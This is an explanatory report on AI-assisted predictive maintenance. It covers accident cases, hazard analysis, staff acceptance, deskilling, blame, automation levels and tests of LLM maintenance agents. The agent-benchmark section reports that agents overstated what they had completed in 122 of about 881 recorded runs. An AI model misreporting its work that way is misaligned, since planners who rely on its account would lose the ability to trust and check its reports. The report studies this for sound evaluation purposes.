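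Such a fault can arise from ordinary maintenance, as it did before the Washington collision. Five days before the accident, technicians finished replacing a component of the track circuit with another manufacturer's part. To get the circuit to work, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which was well within its specification. But the transmitter was already producing the unwanted signal, and the extra power made that signal strong enough for the receiver to register as the real one.

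The replacement was needed as part of a long-term programme to renew old equipment. None of the accidents described here began with unnecessary maintenance, so the danger of such work is inferred from cases like this one. In the trucking study, alerts mainly helped technicians avoid unnecessary repairs, so good advice may reduce this danger, though the study didn't count faults caused by repairs.

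A proper test after the work would probably have prevented the collision. The Metro had developed one after two near-collisions in 2005, when another circuit had also failed to detect trains. The NTSB concluded that this test would have revealed the fault near Fort Totten, but none of the technicians its investigators interviewed was familiar with the test. This suggests that a maintenance scheduler's work orders should include the test that follows a repair, and that the system should monitor a machine more closely for a while after anyone has opened it.

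### What should a hazard analysis cover?

A hazard analysis is a study of how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. One common method is a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works backwards through its possible causes. For a maintenance scheduler, the accident might be an engine failing at sea after the crew postponed its service. The analysts would then ask how the sensors, forecast, screen, operator's decision and repair could each contribute.

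The Metro's 1980 fault tree identified events that could lead to collisions but left out track circuit failures. An analysis of an advisory system could easily leave out forecast errors in the same way, if analysts assume that the model is right and examine only what the operator might do wrong.

A sensor that sends plausible false readings is much harder to notice than a dead one, as the track circuit showed. The analysis should cover what the system displays when data are missing, late or wrong. If the screen looks the same when no data have arrived as when the engine is healthy, the crew may mistake a failed upload for a sign that the engine is healthy. The designers should also check whether one protective device weakens another. In G-REDL's gearbox, the ring of magnets that nobody examined also reduced the chance that debris from the failing module would reach the main detector or the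 oil filter.

Buyers should have a list of the faults that the system can't detect, in words the crew understands. Somebody has to decide which inspection will look for each fault, and the scheduler must not cancel that inspection just because it has raised no alert. At North Hyde, such a list would have put the bushings next to the score of 12.7.

An accurate model may become inaccurate when the ship changes its fuel, its route or the supplier of a part. After each change, someone should check whether the forecasts still hold, and limit postponements until they know. Failures can also take an unfamiliar form. Crews collected large quantities of metal debris over several weeks before a helicopter accident in 1980, but there was only one sign before G-REDL's gear broke in a similar accident. A model trained on cases like the 1980 one might have rated a single particle as a minor risk.

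One AI model may give the same bad advice to a whole fleet, whereas human mistakes vary from ship to ship. Suppose a company postpones the service on ten engines, each with a 2% chance of failing before the new date. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing three or more engines is about 1 in 1,200. Now suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong about a new oil, in which case all ten engines will fail. The expected number of failures is the same, but the chance of losing all ten engines is 1 in 50.

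The Metro had a shared weakness of this kind. After the collision, engineers found the same type of unwanted signal in the transmitters of 208 track circuits, although only eight circuits needed immediate correction. Operators can protect a fleet by staggering postponements, so that a few engines reach their new dates before the others. They can also inspect some engines on the original date and keep at least one method of checking that doesn't depend on the model. A second model trained on the same data offers less protection than it seems to, because it may well make the same mistake.

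The analysis of the organisation's response should specify who receives each type of warning, how soon they must respond, who takes over if they don't, and who must approve a second or third postponement. It should also estimate how many warnings each person will receive a day and how many they can realistically investigate. A firm can test the answers by feeding the record of a past failure into the system during exercises, on a night shift as well as in office hours, and checking whether anyone with the authority to stop the machine finds out before the part would have broken.

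## What changes for workers, skills and responsibility?

Staff may ignore the system even when the firm has decided exactly who must respond to each warning. Whether they use it depends partly on how it changes their jobs, including how much checking it adds and who gets the blame when a proposal turns out badly.

### Why do maintenance staff refuse advice?

Researchers have repeatedly found that maintenance decision-makers refuse to use advice from predictive systems. In *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this by asking how the technology changes people's work. They reviewed research from several fields, including psychology and forecasting, and drew from it ten propositions about how people make decisions with these systems. They interviewed six experts from universities and industry to check that each proposition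 was relevant. Six experts can recognise a real problem, but interviewing them can't establish how common it is or how much a remedy would help.

The researchers used the propositions and interviews to identify four factors that make adoption easier: the decision-maker's trust in the model or its maker, control over the decision, enough mental capacity, and a sound allocation of decisions within the organisation.

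When engineers can't check a model, trust in its maker can partly make up for that. A chief engineer can't see why a neural network moved a service from hour 100 to hour 70, but can phone the analyst who runs it and ask. If the vendor's help desk takes three days to reply, the engineer has only the forecast until then.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even if only slightly. A scheduler could let the chief engineer move any proposed service by up to five running hours. But for the heavily used engine, delaying the service from hour 70 to hour 75 would raise the risk of failure from about 6% to about 15%, so the limit should be tighter when a failure is close.

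For the doctoral project that led to the thesis *Human-Centric Predictive Maintenance* (2025), van Oudenhoven planned experiments that vary how much control people have and how the system words its advice. Van Oudenhoven explains in *Behavioral Maintenance Management* that the experiments measure decision quality as well as acceptance.

The same project included interviews at a private company, where only planners plan maintenance, and a public one, where technicians can also make planning decisions. Neither arrangement is obviously better, since planners and technicians know different things about a job.

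### What happened in the Dutch navy?

In 2019 the Royal Netherlands Navy began a programme to base more maintenance on data, with the patrol ship HNLMS *Groningen* as its test site. *Towards a data-driven naval maintenance organisation* (Tiddens, Ten Zeldam and colleagues, 2024) describes several studies of how staff reacted.

Brus used 12 interviews to look for social barriers to data-driven maintenance in the navy. Employees were generally sceptical about innovations and questioned whether the navy was suited to this one. Many didn't know the programme, and those who did expected very different things from it. Employees also saw data-driven maintenance as an addition to their work rather than part of it.

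Berket applied the Eindhoven framework to a decision-support tool that the navy was developing and found that the pressures against using it outweighed those in favour. Engineers already had a high workload, often had little feeling for data, and found the tool incomplete and difficult to use. Berket suggested giving each engineering section its own data analyst and training the staff. This would add mental capacity in the sections, but the navy would have to hire people before it saved any labour.

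The navy also appointed "data ambassadors" to promote the programme among their colleagues. According to Vermeulen, the ambassadors disagreed about whether it was time to start working with data. Their doubts may have been reasonable, because the navy's ships had traditionally kept their data for only days or weeks, and Tiddens and colleagues say that the industry's failure data is of low quality. Vermeulen recommended using ambassadors only in departments that have plenty of data.

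Some refusals may be right, as they probably were in the trucking study, though much of this research treats refusal as an obstacle to remove. The navy would do better to ask engineers why they refuse than to aim for a high acceptance rate. It would then know to improve the tool if engineers say it takes too long to open, or the data if they say they replaced the sensor the day before.

### From finding faults to judging proposals

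On a traditional inspection round, a technician looks for leaks, listens to bearings and feels for heat. A technician who uses a predictive system more often starts from a list of machines that may have a fault, and has to decide which warnings to believe. This involves less walking and more reading, and much of the work is checking warnings that turn out to be false.

In the earlier example of a factory with 50 machines, the detector raised 108 alerts in 20 weeks, or about 5.4 a week, and 99 of the 108 were false. Suppose the alerts replace a half-hour inspection round on each of five working days. The technician's weekly inspection time falls from 2.5 hours to about 1.4 if each alert takes 15 minutes to check, but rises to 5.4 hours if each takes an hour. It stays the same at about 28 minutes per alert. If the firm keeps the rounds as well, checking the alerts is extra work.

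Psychologists often analyse such changes with the job demands-resources model. Demands, such as workload, take effort and can drain people's energy and health when they are heavy. Resources, such as autonomy and support from colleagues, help and motivate people. *Human-centered AI implementation from a job demands-resources perspective* (Demerouti, 2026) argues that AI can become either a demand or a resource, depending on how an organisation designs and introduces it. AI can take over repetitive analysis, but it can also add checking, error correction and new things to learn.

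Demerouti, van Oudenhoven and two colleagues applied the model to maintenance in *Preparing for predictive maintenance* (2025), which examines employees' views of their job demands and resources before and after the technology arrives. The study was part of PrimaVera, a Dutch research project that ran from 2020 to 2025. Its partners included the navy and the national railways, according to the University of Twente's *Predictive maintenance for very effective asset management*. PrimaVera also offers employers a free method for examining how maintenance staff experience their work and technology. The method requires a workplace where employees have some autonomy. Because it records subjective experience, it can't show how well the technology works, and a crew might be happy with a scheduler whose forecasts are poor.

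Variety may matter as much as the amount of work. *Exploring the delicate relation between technological innovations and work quality* (2025), a study of Dutch civil servants, found that those who felt new technology had increased their workload reported more symptoms of burnout. Those who felt it had made their tasks more varied reported fewer symptoms and more engagement. These are correlations among office workers, and people with burnout may notice extra work more. Still, they give a maintenance manager a reason not to have one technician read alerts full time. Rotating the job would keep all the technicians in contact with the machines.

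Demerouti also describes 25 interviews about working with robots. Employees expected problems such as less mental and physical engagement, and a division of tasks based on what the robot can do. A maintenance system can create the same division without anyone planning it. If engineers automate every part of fault-finding that software can do, technicians get whatever is left, even if it doesn't add up to a sensible job.

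### Does the system erode the skills it depends on?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the most famous version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave the rest to a person.
2. The rest includes the unusual and difficult cases, where the automation fails or doesn't apply.
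3. People handle difficult cases well only if they keep practising and see the results of what they do.
4. Automation takes away most of that practice, because it handles the ordinary cases.

The operator needs more skill than before but has fewer chances to acquire it. Bainbridge noted that the first generation of operators may do well because they learned the job by hand, but their successors will lack that experience. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, since they so rarely have to step in.

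A system that diagnoses routine faults can leave new technicians with too few ordinary cases to compare difficult ones with. Suppose a technician used to diagnose 100 faults a year, 90 routine and 10 difficult, and a new system now diagnoses the routine ones correctly. An experienced technician can still compare difficult faults with the hundreds of routine ones they have already seen. After five years, a new technician will have seen 50 difficult faults, as before, but will have missed the 450 routine ones from which earlier technicians learned things like how a bearing sounds when it is just old.

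The argument that automation erodes skills applies less neatly to maintenance than to control rooms. Technicians still have to take the engine apart, so they stay familiar with the machine in a way that someone watching a screen might not. They are more likely to lose the ability to notice and diagnose a fault than the ability to repair it. Technicians can also learn from the system. If it directs a new technician to a bearing and the technician finds a crack, they gain experience that might otherwise have taken years to come along. Some skills may not be worth keeping, such as diagnosing a fault that the software always catches and that does no harm if it is missed.

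No study seems to have measured maintenance staff's diagnostic skill before and after they began using AI. *Worker attributes and training needs for maintenance technicians* (Pettersson, Ramhult and colleagues, 2026) draws on 21 interviews and two visits to a Swedish battery factory, but it is about the attributes and training technicians need. *Skills Shift*, an article in the trade magazine Maintworld, warns that automating the "stepping stones" of a career is risky when the industry already has a skills gap. This agrees with Bainbridge, but it is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. The closest industrial case in the research on teaming is the robot for wiring control cabinets, where workers' skills declined as the developers pursued full automation.

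Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, provide a more direct measurement from medicine. They studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel, and compared only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting growths on a video is also a faster and more visual task than choosing a maintenance date. But the doctors were experienced and the comparison covered only a few months, so it would be unwise to assume that skill fades slowly or only among beginners.

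Better performance with AI doesn't show that workers are learning. Demerouti cites productivity gains of 14–15% from AI in customer support and says that less experienced employees tend to gain more. A new technician with a good scheduler may make nearly the same decisions as a veteran, but this benefit lasts only while the scheduler works. To find out what the technician has learned, the firm has to take the scheduler away for a while.

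A workshop could use old cases to check cheaply whether its technicians are losing diagnostic skill. Once a year, each technician would diagnose 20 past faults from the raw data, without seeing the AI system's answer, and then learn what the repair crew found. The exercise would also provide some of the practice technicians miss when the system diagnoses faults for them. Twenty cases are too few to judge one person's skill reliably, but a workshop of 15 technicians would have 300 answers a year to pool for a measure of the group.

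### A planner and a manager can read the same proposal differently

An operator can fully understand a proposal and still reject it because accepting would be bad for the operator. For example, postponing the lightly used engine's service from hour 100 to hour 130 saves about 0.3 of the cost of one service and carries a failure risk of about 2.3%. If a failure costs 10 times as much as a service, the company should accept the proposal, because the expected loss is about 0.2 of the cost of one service.

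Suppose the planner gets the blame for any breakdown, but nobody notices when a part is thrown away with 30 good hours left. The planner then gains nothing by accepting advice to run the part longer, and takes on all the risk. Refusing is the sensible choice for the planner, although it costs the company money every time.

A manager whose bonus depends on uptime would judge postponing a service differently. Suppose a service takes 8 hours and a breakdown stops the engine for 72. Postponing by 30 hours saves about 2.4 hours of planned stops and adds about 1.5 hours of expected breakdown time, so the manager accepts. The manager would still accept if the tow and ruined parts made a failure cost as much as 20 services, because neither affects uptime, but the company should then refuse. The problem is worse if the bonus counts uptime only up to a deadline, such as hour 120, because the manager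 can move the whole 8-hour stop and part of the risk into the next period.

Recording the system's advice changes the incentives again. If a planner rejects a proposal to service an engine early and the engine then fails, there is written evidence that the planner ignored a warning. A planner who accepts the proposal and replaces a healthy part is safe from blame, and one who refuses to postpone a service will almost never be proved wrong. Planners who mainly want to avoid blame will therefore accept most proposals to advance a service and refuse most proposals to postpone one. In the Seanatic experiment, students who saw the risks treated critical work the same way, although they had no jobs to lose, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that someone fears blame.

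If a contract penalises the vendor for missed failures but not for false alerts, the vendor will probably set the alarm limit low, and technicians will spend more time checking false alerts.

One remedy is to judge planners on what they could have known when they made the decision. A manager would look at a sample of decisions, including those that turned out well, and ask whether each made sense given the risk and the cost that day. This takes more effort than counting breakdowns, but counting breakdowns penalizes a planner who reasonably accepted a 2% risk of a breakdown and was unlucky. After seeing that happen once, the other planners will stop taking such risks.

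### Monitoring the worker as well as the machine

Methods similar to those that detect a worn bearing can also detect fatigue in workers. Wearable sensors can record heart rate, sweating and muscle activity, and cameras can estimate how far a worker has to bend or reach. Pereira and colleagues describe a sensor network that predicted physical fatigue in 43 workers at a real factory. The models performed much worse on a different demographic group from the one they were trained on.

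Such monitoring could help an operator who judges maintenance proposals. If the chief engineer has been on duty for 14 hours, which a duty roster would show without any sensor, a scheduler could hold back a routine question until morning. But the relevant problem in this work is mental overload, which is harder to detect than physical fatigue. Pereira and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found no reliable method for assessing mental workload across different workplaces. Brain sensors need special equipment and give poor readings when people move, and questionnaires interrupt the job.

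Pereira and colleagues found that workers almost never take part in the processes that adapt their tasks and workloads. One platform they describe combines workers' bodily data with production data for managers to analyse later, but it doesn't change anyone's workload at the time. A technician could reasonably see that as surveillance with no benefit to them.

The maintenance management system is a less visible form of monitoring. It can record who accepted each proposal, when, and after how many seconds, as well as the dates that operators enter before they see a proposal. If a manager uses those dates to rank staff, operators will soon learn to enter whatever date the system is likely to propose, and the data will lose their value. The firm could avoid this by promising in advance to analyse the dates only for the crew as a whole and by leaving them out of performance reviews.

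### Who gets the blame?

After an accident, the same records will also show whose name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

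One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts still stressed the operators' mistakes. Elish objects that responsibility stays with the human at the controls after much of the control has moved elsewhere, but doesn't claim that operators never make mistakes.

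An operator who has two hours a day to approve 200 maintenance recommendations has 36 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the operator can do only eight. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, eight random checks would catch fewer than one of the 20 errors on average, and about 19 would go through under the operator's name. If one of those errors wrecks an engine, the record will show that a qualified person approved the decision, but not that the company had allowed about half a minute for it.

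### Measuring a person's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much the person contributes. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a choice between two options goes one way with probability q, its entropy in bits is

H = −q × log₂(q) − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

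A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In a simple case like this one, the person's share of the responsibility is

Responsibility = H(final decision, once the system's advice is known) / H(final decision)

If an observer can predict the final decision perfectly from the advice, the person has added nothing and the share is 0. If the advice doesn't help predict the decision at all, the share is 1.

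Suppose half of the 200 recommendations are to service a machine this week and half are to leave it alone. The operator can approve or reverse each one, and reverses both kinds equally often. Before anyone sees the advice, the final decision is then as uncertain as a coin toss, and the shares are as follows.

| Recommendations reversed (of 200) | Operator's share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
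| 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 47% |
| 100 | 100% |

An operator who approves everything makes a measured contribution of zero to decisions about which machines get serviced, whatever their job title. This quantifies Elish's complaint, since the operator might still take all of the blame for those decisions.

The measure gives odd results at both extremes, though. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the 200 recommendations reverses about 100 of them and scores 100%, while making the maintenance much worse. An operator who studies all 200, finds them correct and approves them scores 0%, the same as one who approves them all without looking. The formula measures only influence on the outcome and leaves out care, knowledge and the power to refuse, which also matter to moral responsibility.

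Douer and Meyer also calculate what the share would be if the person used the system as well as possible. That share shrinks as the system gets better relative to the person. *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021) tested the model in two laboratory experiments, in which participants classified items with help from systems of differing quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was best for the result.

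If a firm's AI scheduler is very good, operators should follow it, but they will then contribute little to decisions, and calling them the responsible decision-makers will be partly untrue. If the firm presses them to contribute more, they may overrule good advice.

### The case for a named approver

Many engineers and managers would say that a named person has to sign for maintenance decisions. Otherwise, the vendor can blame the shipping company's data, the company can blame the vendor's model, and the crew may never learn who was supposed to prevent the failure. A person who expects to be held responsible for a decision also has a reason to look at it. Aviation has long worked this way, with an authorised engineer signing for maintenance before an aircraft returns to service. Shneiderman's objection to calling software a teammate supports this view, because a scheduler can't be held responsible.

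This is a good argument for having a named person, but it doesn't show that the person should be whoever clicks "approve". The aircraft engineer's signature is meaningful because the engineer has the training to judge the work and the authority to keep the aircraft on the ground. An operator who gets eight proposals a day and can refuse them is in a similar position. An operator who gets 200 is unlikely to have time to judge each one, so their signature is weak evidence that they reviewed the work.

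For those 200, the manager who set the workload and whoever chose the level of risk at which the system recommends a service have the real control. Their names could go on the record too. The operator would then answer for the proposals there was time to check, and the manager for those approved after a 36-second look. It would also help if operators could say "I approved it because I had 60 more to get through" without being punished, because the company would then have a chance to fix the workload before another engine fails.

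## How much of the decision should the system be allowed to make?

An operator with 36 seconds for each of 200 proposals isn't deciding much. The company could hire more planners or let the system settle some of the proposals alone. The system could also do only part of a decision and leave the rest to a person.

### Which parts can a firm automate?

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each one a little or a lot. Many other scales run in a single line from manual to fully automatic, which makes it hard to describe a system that does all the analysis but none of the deciding. Deakin University's *Automation framework* (2018) lists 19 distinct levels from the literature, including "Executes with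 Human Approval" and "Executes If No Human Veto", although a typical scale has no more than ten.

Four kinds of maintenance system fit the scheme roughly as follows.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | High | High | None | None |
| Proposal | High | High | Medium: it offers one date | Low: it enters the date once the operator accepts |
| Change that takes effect unless vetoed | High | High | High: the operator can only object | High, after a waiting period |
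| Automatic work order | High | High | Full | Full in the software, but a technician does the work |

The alerts in the trucking study automated much of the analysis but left the decision entirely to the technician. By contrast, an ordinary maintenance management system that issues a work order every January acts automatically without analysing anything.

The last column does not separate early maintenance from postponed maintenance, which gets less human checking at the same level of automation. When software orders an early engine service, a technician still has to go to the engine and may notice that the order is a mistake. When software postpones a service from hour 100 to hour 130, nobody has to do anything. Mistaken postponements are also more dangerous than mistaken early services.

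### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. Some researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

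The finding favours systems that forecast failures over systems that set maintenance dates, but it may not apply to experts. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported not finding the trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator, and questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks carry over to complex work.

Maintenance planners are experts, like the nuclear operators, but they usually have more time. If a scheduler stops working on Monday, the planner can go back to the handbook intervals by Tuesday. Wrong dates that look plausible are much harder to recover from, which is another reason to keep inspecting a few parts on their original dates.

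### What can maintenance agents do?

Most of the systems described so far make forecasts from sensor readings. Newer ones can also read manuals and repair notes, because engineers build them on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An agent of this kind takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, runs other programs to carry them out and changes its plan if a step fails.

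*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an agent that IBM researchers developed with data from 11 chillers, the machines that cool large buildings. The old work orders had no consistent labels, so the researchers used a language model to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes and sort the orders into them. An engineer can ask about a particular chiller and period, and the agent writes and runs a short program to find the answer. It can also predict which jobs are likely to come up, recommend a job in response to an alert, or suggest doing several jobs during the same stop. The paper demonstrates the agent on historical data and doesn't show that its recommendations reduced breakdowns.

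*Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* (Di Maggio, 2025), a review from the Polytechnic of Turin, separates "soft" agents, which work only with information, from "hard" agents, which can act on physical equipment. A soft agent might diagnose a fault, fill in a draft work order or prepare a purchase request. A hard agent might slow an engine down. The distinction is useful for security, but it can make soft agents sound safer than they are, because a soft agent with permission to postpone services could still cause a breakdown.

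Agents increasingly reach plant data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting language models to outside programs and data. One connection might supply sensor readings, and another might give access to the maintenance management system. Di Maggio found no solid cases of MCP being used in predictive maintenance by October 2025. A few months later, *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cited a connector for Maximo, IBM's maintenance management system.

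These connections are also a good place to limit an agent's authority. If the connection lets the agent read work orders but not create them, the agent can't issue one, whatever it concludes. An instruction to ask before issuing work orders is weaker protection, because the agent may misinterpret it.

### How well do the agents perform?

The best-known test is *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which IBM researchers developed with reliability engineers over 18 months. The paper describes 141 tasks about four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre. In one task, a user asks for next week's energy consumption for a chiller whose recorded power use has been zero for days. The right response is to say that the chiller was off and there isn't enough data for a forecast.

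The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. Another model's score rose from 59% to 66% when the specialised agents under its control could ask clarifying questions. The best result fell to 46% when the agents drew up a complete plan before starting instead of deciding one step at a time. Two smaller models did well at reading sensors but completed only 2 and 7 of the 36 work order tasks.

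Some of the errors would be hard for a planner to spot. In about 881 recorded runs, the researchers found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. A planner who reads that the agent has checked the spare parts and booked a technician may have no reason to look again. Showing the planner the booking record from the maintenance management system would be safer than showing the agent's account of it.

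Part of the problem is how plants store their data. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) put the AssetOpsBench data into a knowledge graph, the kind of linked database described earlier for milling machines. GPT-4 only had to write a query, and the database did the counting and matching. GPT-4's score rose from 65% to 82–83%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the software company whose database they used, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The result is plausible, though, because many of the original failures were miscounted events and invented equipment names.

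Li and colleagues gave more recent models 99 tasks involving engines, bearings, motors and batteries. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% with specialised forecasting tools and 25% without them. Most failures came from running the right tools in the wrong order. The score also fell from 84.1% on familiar types of task to 42.7% when the agent had to transfer from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors. A company that tests an agent on its pumps therefore can't assume it will work on its compressors.

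Choosing a repair seems even harder. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 29 models on recommending maintenance actions, and only 5 scored above 50% on the harder version of the test. The most accurate model's recommendations would not have saved the most money, which fits the earlier point that some mistakes cost much more than others.

Test scores can also mislead buyers. In a competition based on AssetOpsBench, teams improved their agents on 11 public tasks, and the organisers then tested the agents on 11 hidden ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between public and hidden scores for carrying out tasks. The public leader fell from 73% to 45%, equivalent to three fewer tasks. With so few tasks and only 13 entries, chance could explain much of the change in rankings, which is itself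 a reason not to buy an agent on the strength of a small test. The best entries in this part of the competition mostly added safeguards, such as a fallback for failed steps, rather than new designs.

Agents can also build the forecasting models. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) gave agents two hours to write a failure predictor from data on some machines, then tested it on machines or operating conditions the agent hadn't seen. Across 24 public datasets, the predictors written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 43% less error than a simple baseline and beat most of the published methods that the researchers reproduced for comparison.

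But in 5 of 58 runs, Astra's predictor was worse than the baseline. The 43% average counts those runs as zero improvement. When Chen and colleagues let scores go below zero, Astra's average fell to 34% and another model, Kimi K3, came out slightly ahead. A plant could benefit from such an agent if it compared each new predictor with the old one on data from machines not used to develop either one. Di Maggio similarly recommends that agents prepare and test a new model but leave its release to someone else.

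### Which of these systems are in use?

Little of this evidence comes from working plants. Most of the tests used stored data, and the agents' answers had no effect on when machines were serviced. Patel and colleagues do report 42 tasks from a live production deployment, on which a domain expert judged more than 90% of the answers correct. On 15 tasks about a metro train's compressor, the completion rate was only 26.7%. Di Maggio also cites a report from the oil and gas industry that operational productivity rose by 20% after engineers began using language models to search manuals and past events.

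Both deployments support people who make decisions, and neither shows that an agent can safely change maintenance dates by itself. Di Maggio similarly expects near-term value from agents that provide information and decision support, and calls for better tests, safety evidence and governance before they get more autonomy. The models have improved since that review, but the field evidence Di Maggio called for is still scarce.

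Li and colleagues say that industrial studies typically require about 85% accuracy before a system works unsupervised. A single figure can't suit every job. An agent that is right 85% of the time might be good enough to schedule turbocharger cleaning, but letting it schedule safety valve tests would be dangerous.

### Three jobs on one ship

A shipping company could decide how much authority to give its scheduler on each job by considering how bad a mistake would be, whether the crew could reverse it, how much time they would have, and how much evidence there is that the scheduler is reliable. The evidence of reliability is the easiest of these to underestimate.

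Suppose a scheduler has postponed n jobs without causing harm. If the true rate of harmful postponements is r, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n jobs is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. The company therefore needs about 60 postponements without harm to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 20 does harm. If one of them did harm, it would need about 95 postponements in total.

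The table applies this to a fleet that sees 240 postponements of each job a year. The acceptable rates are invented.

| | Cleaning a turbocharger | Changing an oil filter | Testing a safety valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if too late | The engine burns more fuel | Dirty oil damages the bearings | Pressure builds up and something bursts |
| Warning before harm | Weeks | Hours or days | Usually none |
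| Can the crew reverse the delay? | Yes, at the next port | Yes, if they notice in time | Yes, but nothing prompts them to |
| Acceptable rate of harmful delays | 1 in 20 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmless cases needed | 60 | 900 | 30,000 |
| Time to collect them | 3 months | Almost 4 years | 125 years |

Within a season, the scheduler could gain the authority to reschedule turbocharger cleaning. It might start by proposing dates, then move them by up to 20% of the cleaning interval without approval and notify the chief engineer afterward. If fuel consumption rises, the crew can clean the turbocharger sooner.

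Postponing an oil filter change needs a person's approval for longer. The same version of the model probably won't remain in use for four years, and each major update would weaken the old evidence. The worst likely result of bringing a filter change forward is a wasted filter and an hour's work, so the scheduler could start doing that by itself much sooner, perhaps with a monthly limit on extra changes.

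A safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high. If it sticks shut, the engine still runs normally, and the sensors may show nothing until the crew needs the valve. Suppose each valve sticks once in 50 years on average, and the crew tests it every year. A stuck valve will go unnoticed for an average of six months, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time. Testing every 18 months raises that to 1.5%. This increases the risk of a burst by half, and the vibration data would not show the increase.

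The scheduler should therefore not be allowed to postpone the valve test. It can still issue the work order automatically on the fixed date and remind someone if the test doesn't happen. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, this fully automates acting but does not automate deciding. The arrangement uses no AI and is probably the best one for this job.

None of the three jobs is an emergency. If a bearing is overheating and will seize in two minutes, waiting for someone to approve a shutdown has the same effect as refusing one. An automatic shutdown may then be right even though the stakes are high, provided stopping is safer than running, which it might not be on a ship in a narrow channel.

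### Approval, veto or limits?

There are three common ways to divide authority over a change of date. A person can approve every change. The system can announce changes that take effect unless someone vetoes them, which lets the planner concentrate on the exceptions. Or the system can act without approval within limits and ask about anything outside them.

Requiring a planner to approve every decision works well when the decisions are few and important. When there are many, the planner has too little time to check each one properly. Suppose a planner has five hours a week to review 100 proposals, 10 of which are wrong. That leaves three minutes per proposal. If a three-minute check catches 30% of the wrong ones, the planner would catch three and approve the other seven.

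Now suppose the software marks 25 proposals as doubtful and lets the other 75 take effect. The planner has 12 minutes for each doubtful proposal, enough to catch 80% of the wrong ones. If the doubtful group contains 7 of the 10 wrong proposals, the planner catches between 5 and 6. But if the software marks proposals no better than chance, the group contains only 2 or 3 wrong ones and the planner catches about 2, fewer than before. With these figures, approval by exception is better only if the software marks at least about 4 of the 10 wrong proposals as doubtful. A firm should measure how many wrong proposals the software marks before it stops reviewing the rest.

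A veto also changes what happens when nobody responds, perhaps because the planner is ill or the ship has lost its satellite link. If the system needs approval, the old date stands, so the heavily used engine is still due for service at hour 100, by which time it will probably have failed. If the system can act unless vetoed, the service moves to hour 70. But when the system proposes postponing a service, the veto rule lets an engine run longer without anyone having agreed to it.

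It therefore seems sensible to let the scheduler move a service earlier unless someone objects, but to require approval before it postpones one. The firm still has to check that the crew can do the earlier work safely, and that the scheduler doesn't fill the week with unnecessary services. The time allowed for objections should start only when someone has opened the message proposing the change.

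Limits save the most time, but their wording matters. A scheduler allowed to postpone a service by up to 30 hours at a time could make both of the delays described earlier for the lightly used engine without asking anyone. Measuring the 30 hours from the original date would prevent it from making the second delay on its own. A limit on the forecast risk would also help, but it shouldn't be the only one, because if the model underestimates the risk, a delay could appear to be within the limit when it isn't.

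The limits also need to be prohibitions rather than penalties. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compared ways of scheduling maintenance for several bearings at once, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to keep costs down. The learned schedulers still let some bearings fail even when the penalty for failure was very high. A scheduler that minimises average cost can accept a rare failure at almost any finite penalty. If the company never wants a valve test to be late, it should make late tests impossible for the scheduler to choose instead of attaching a large penalty to them.

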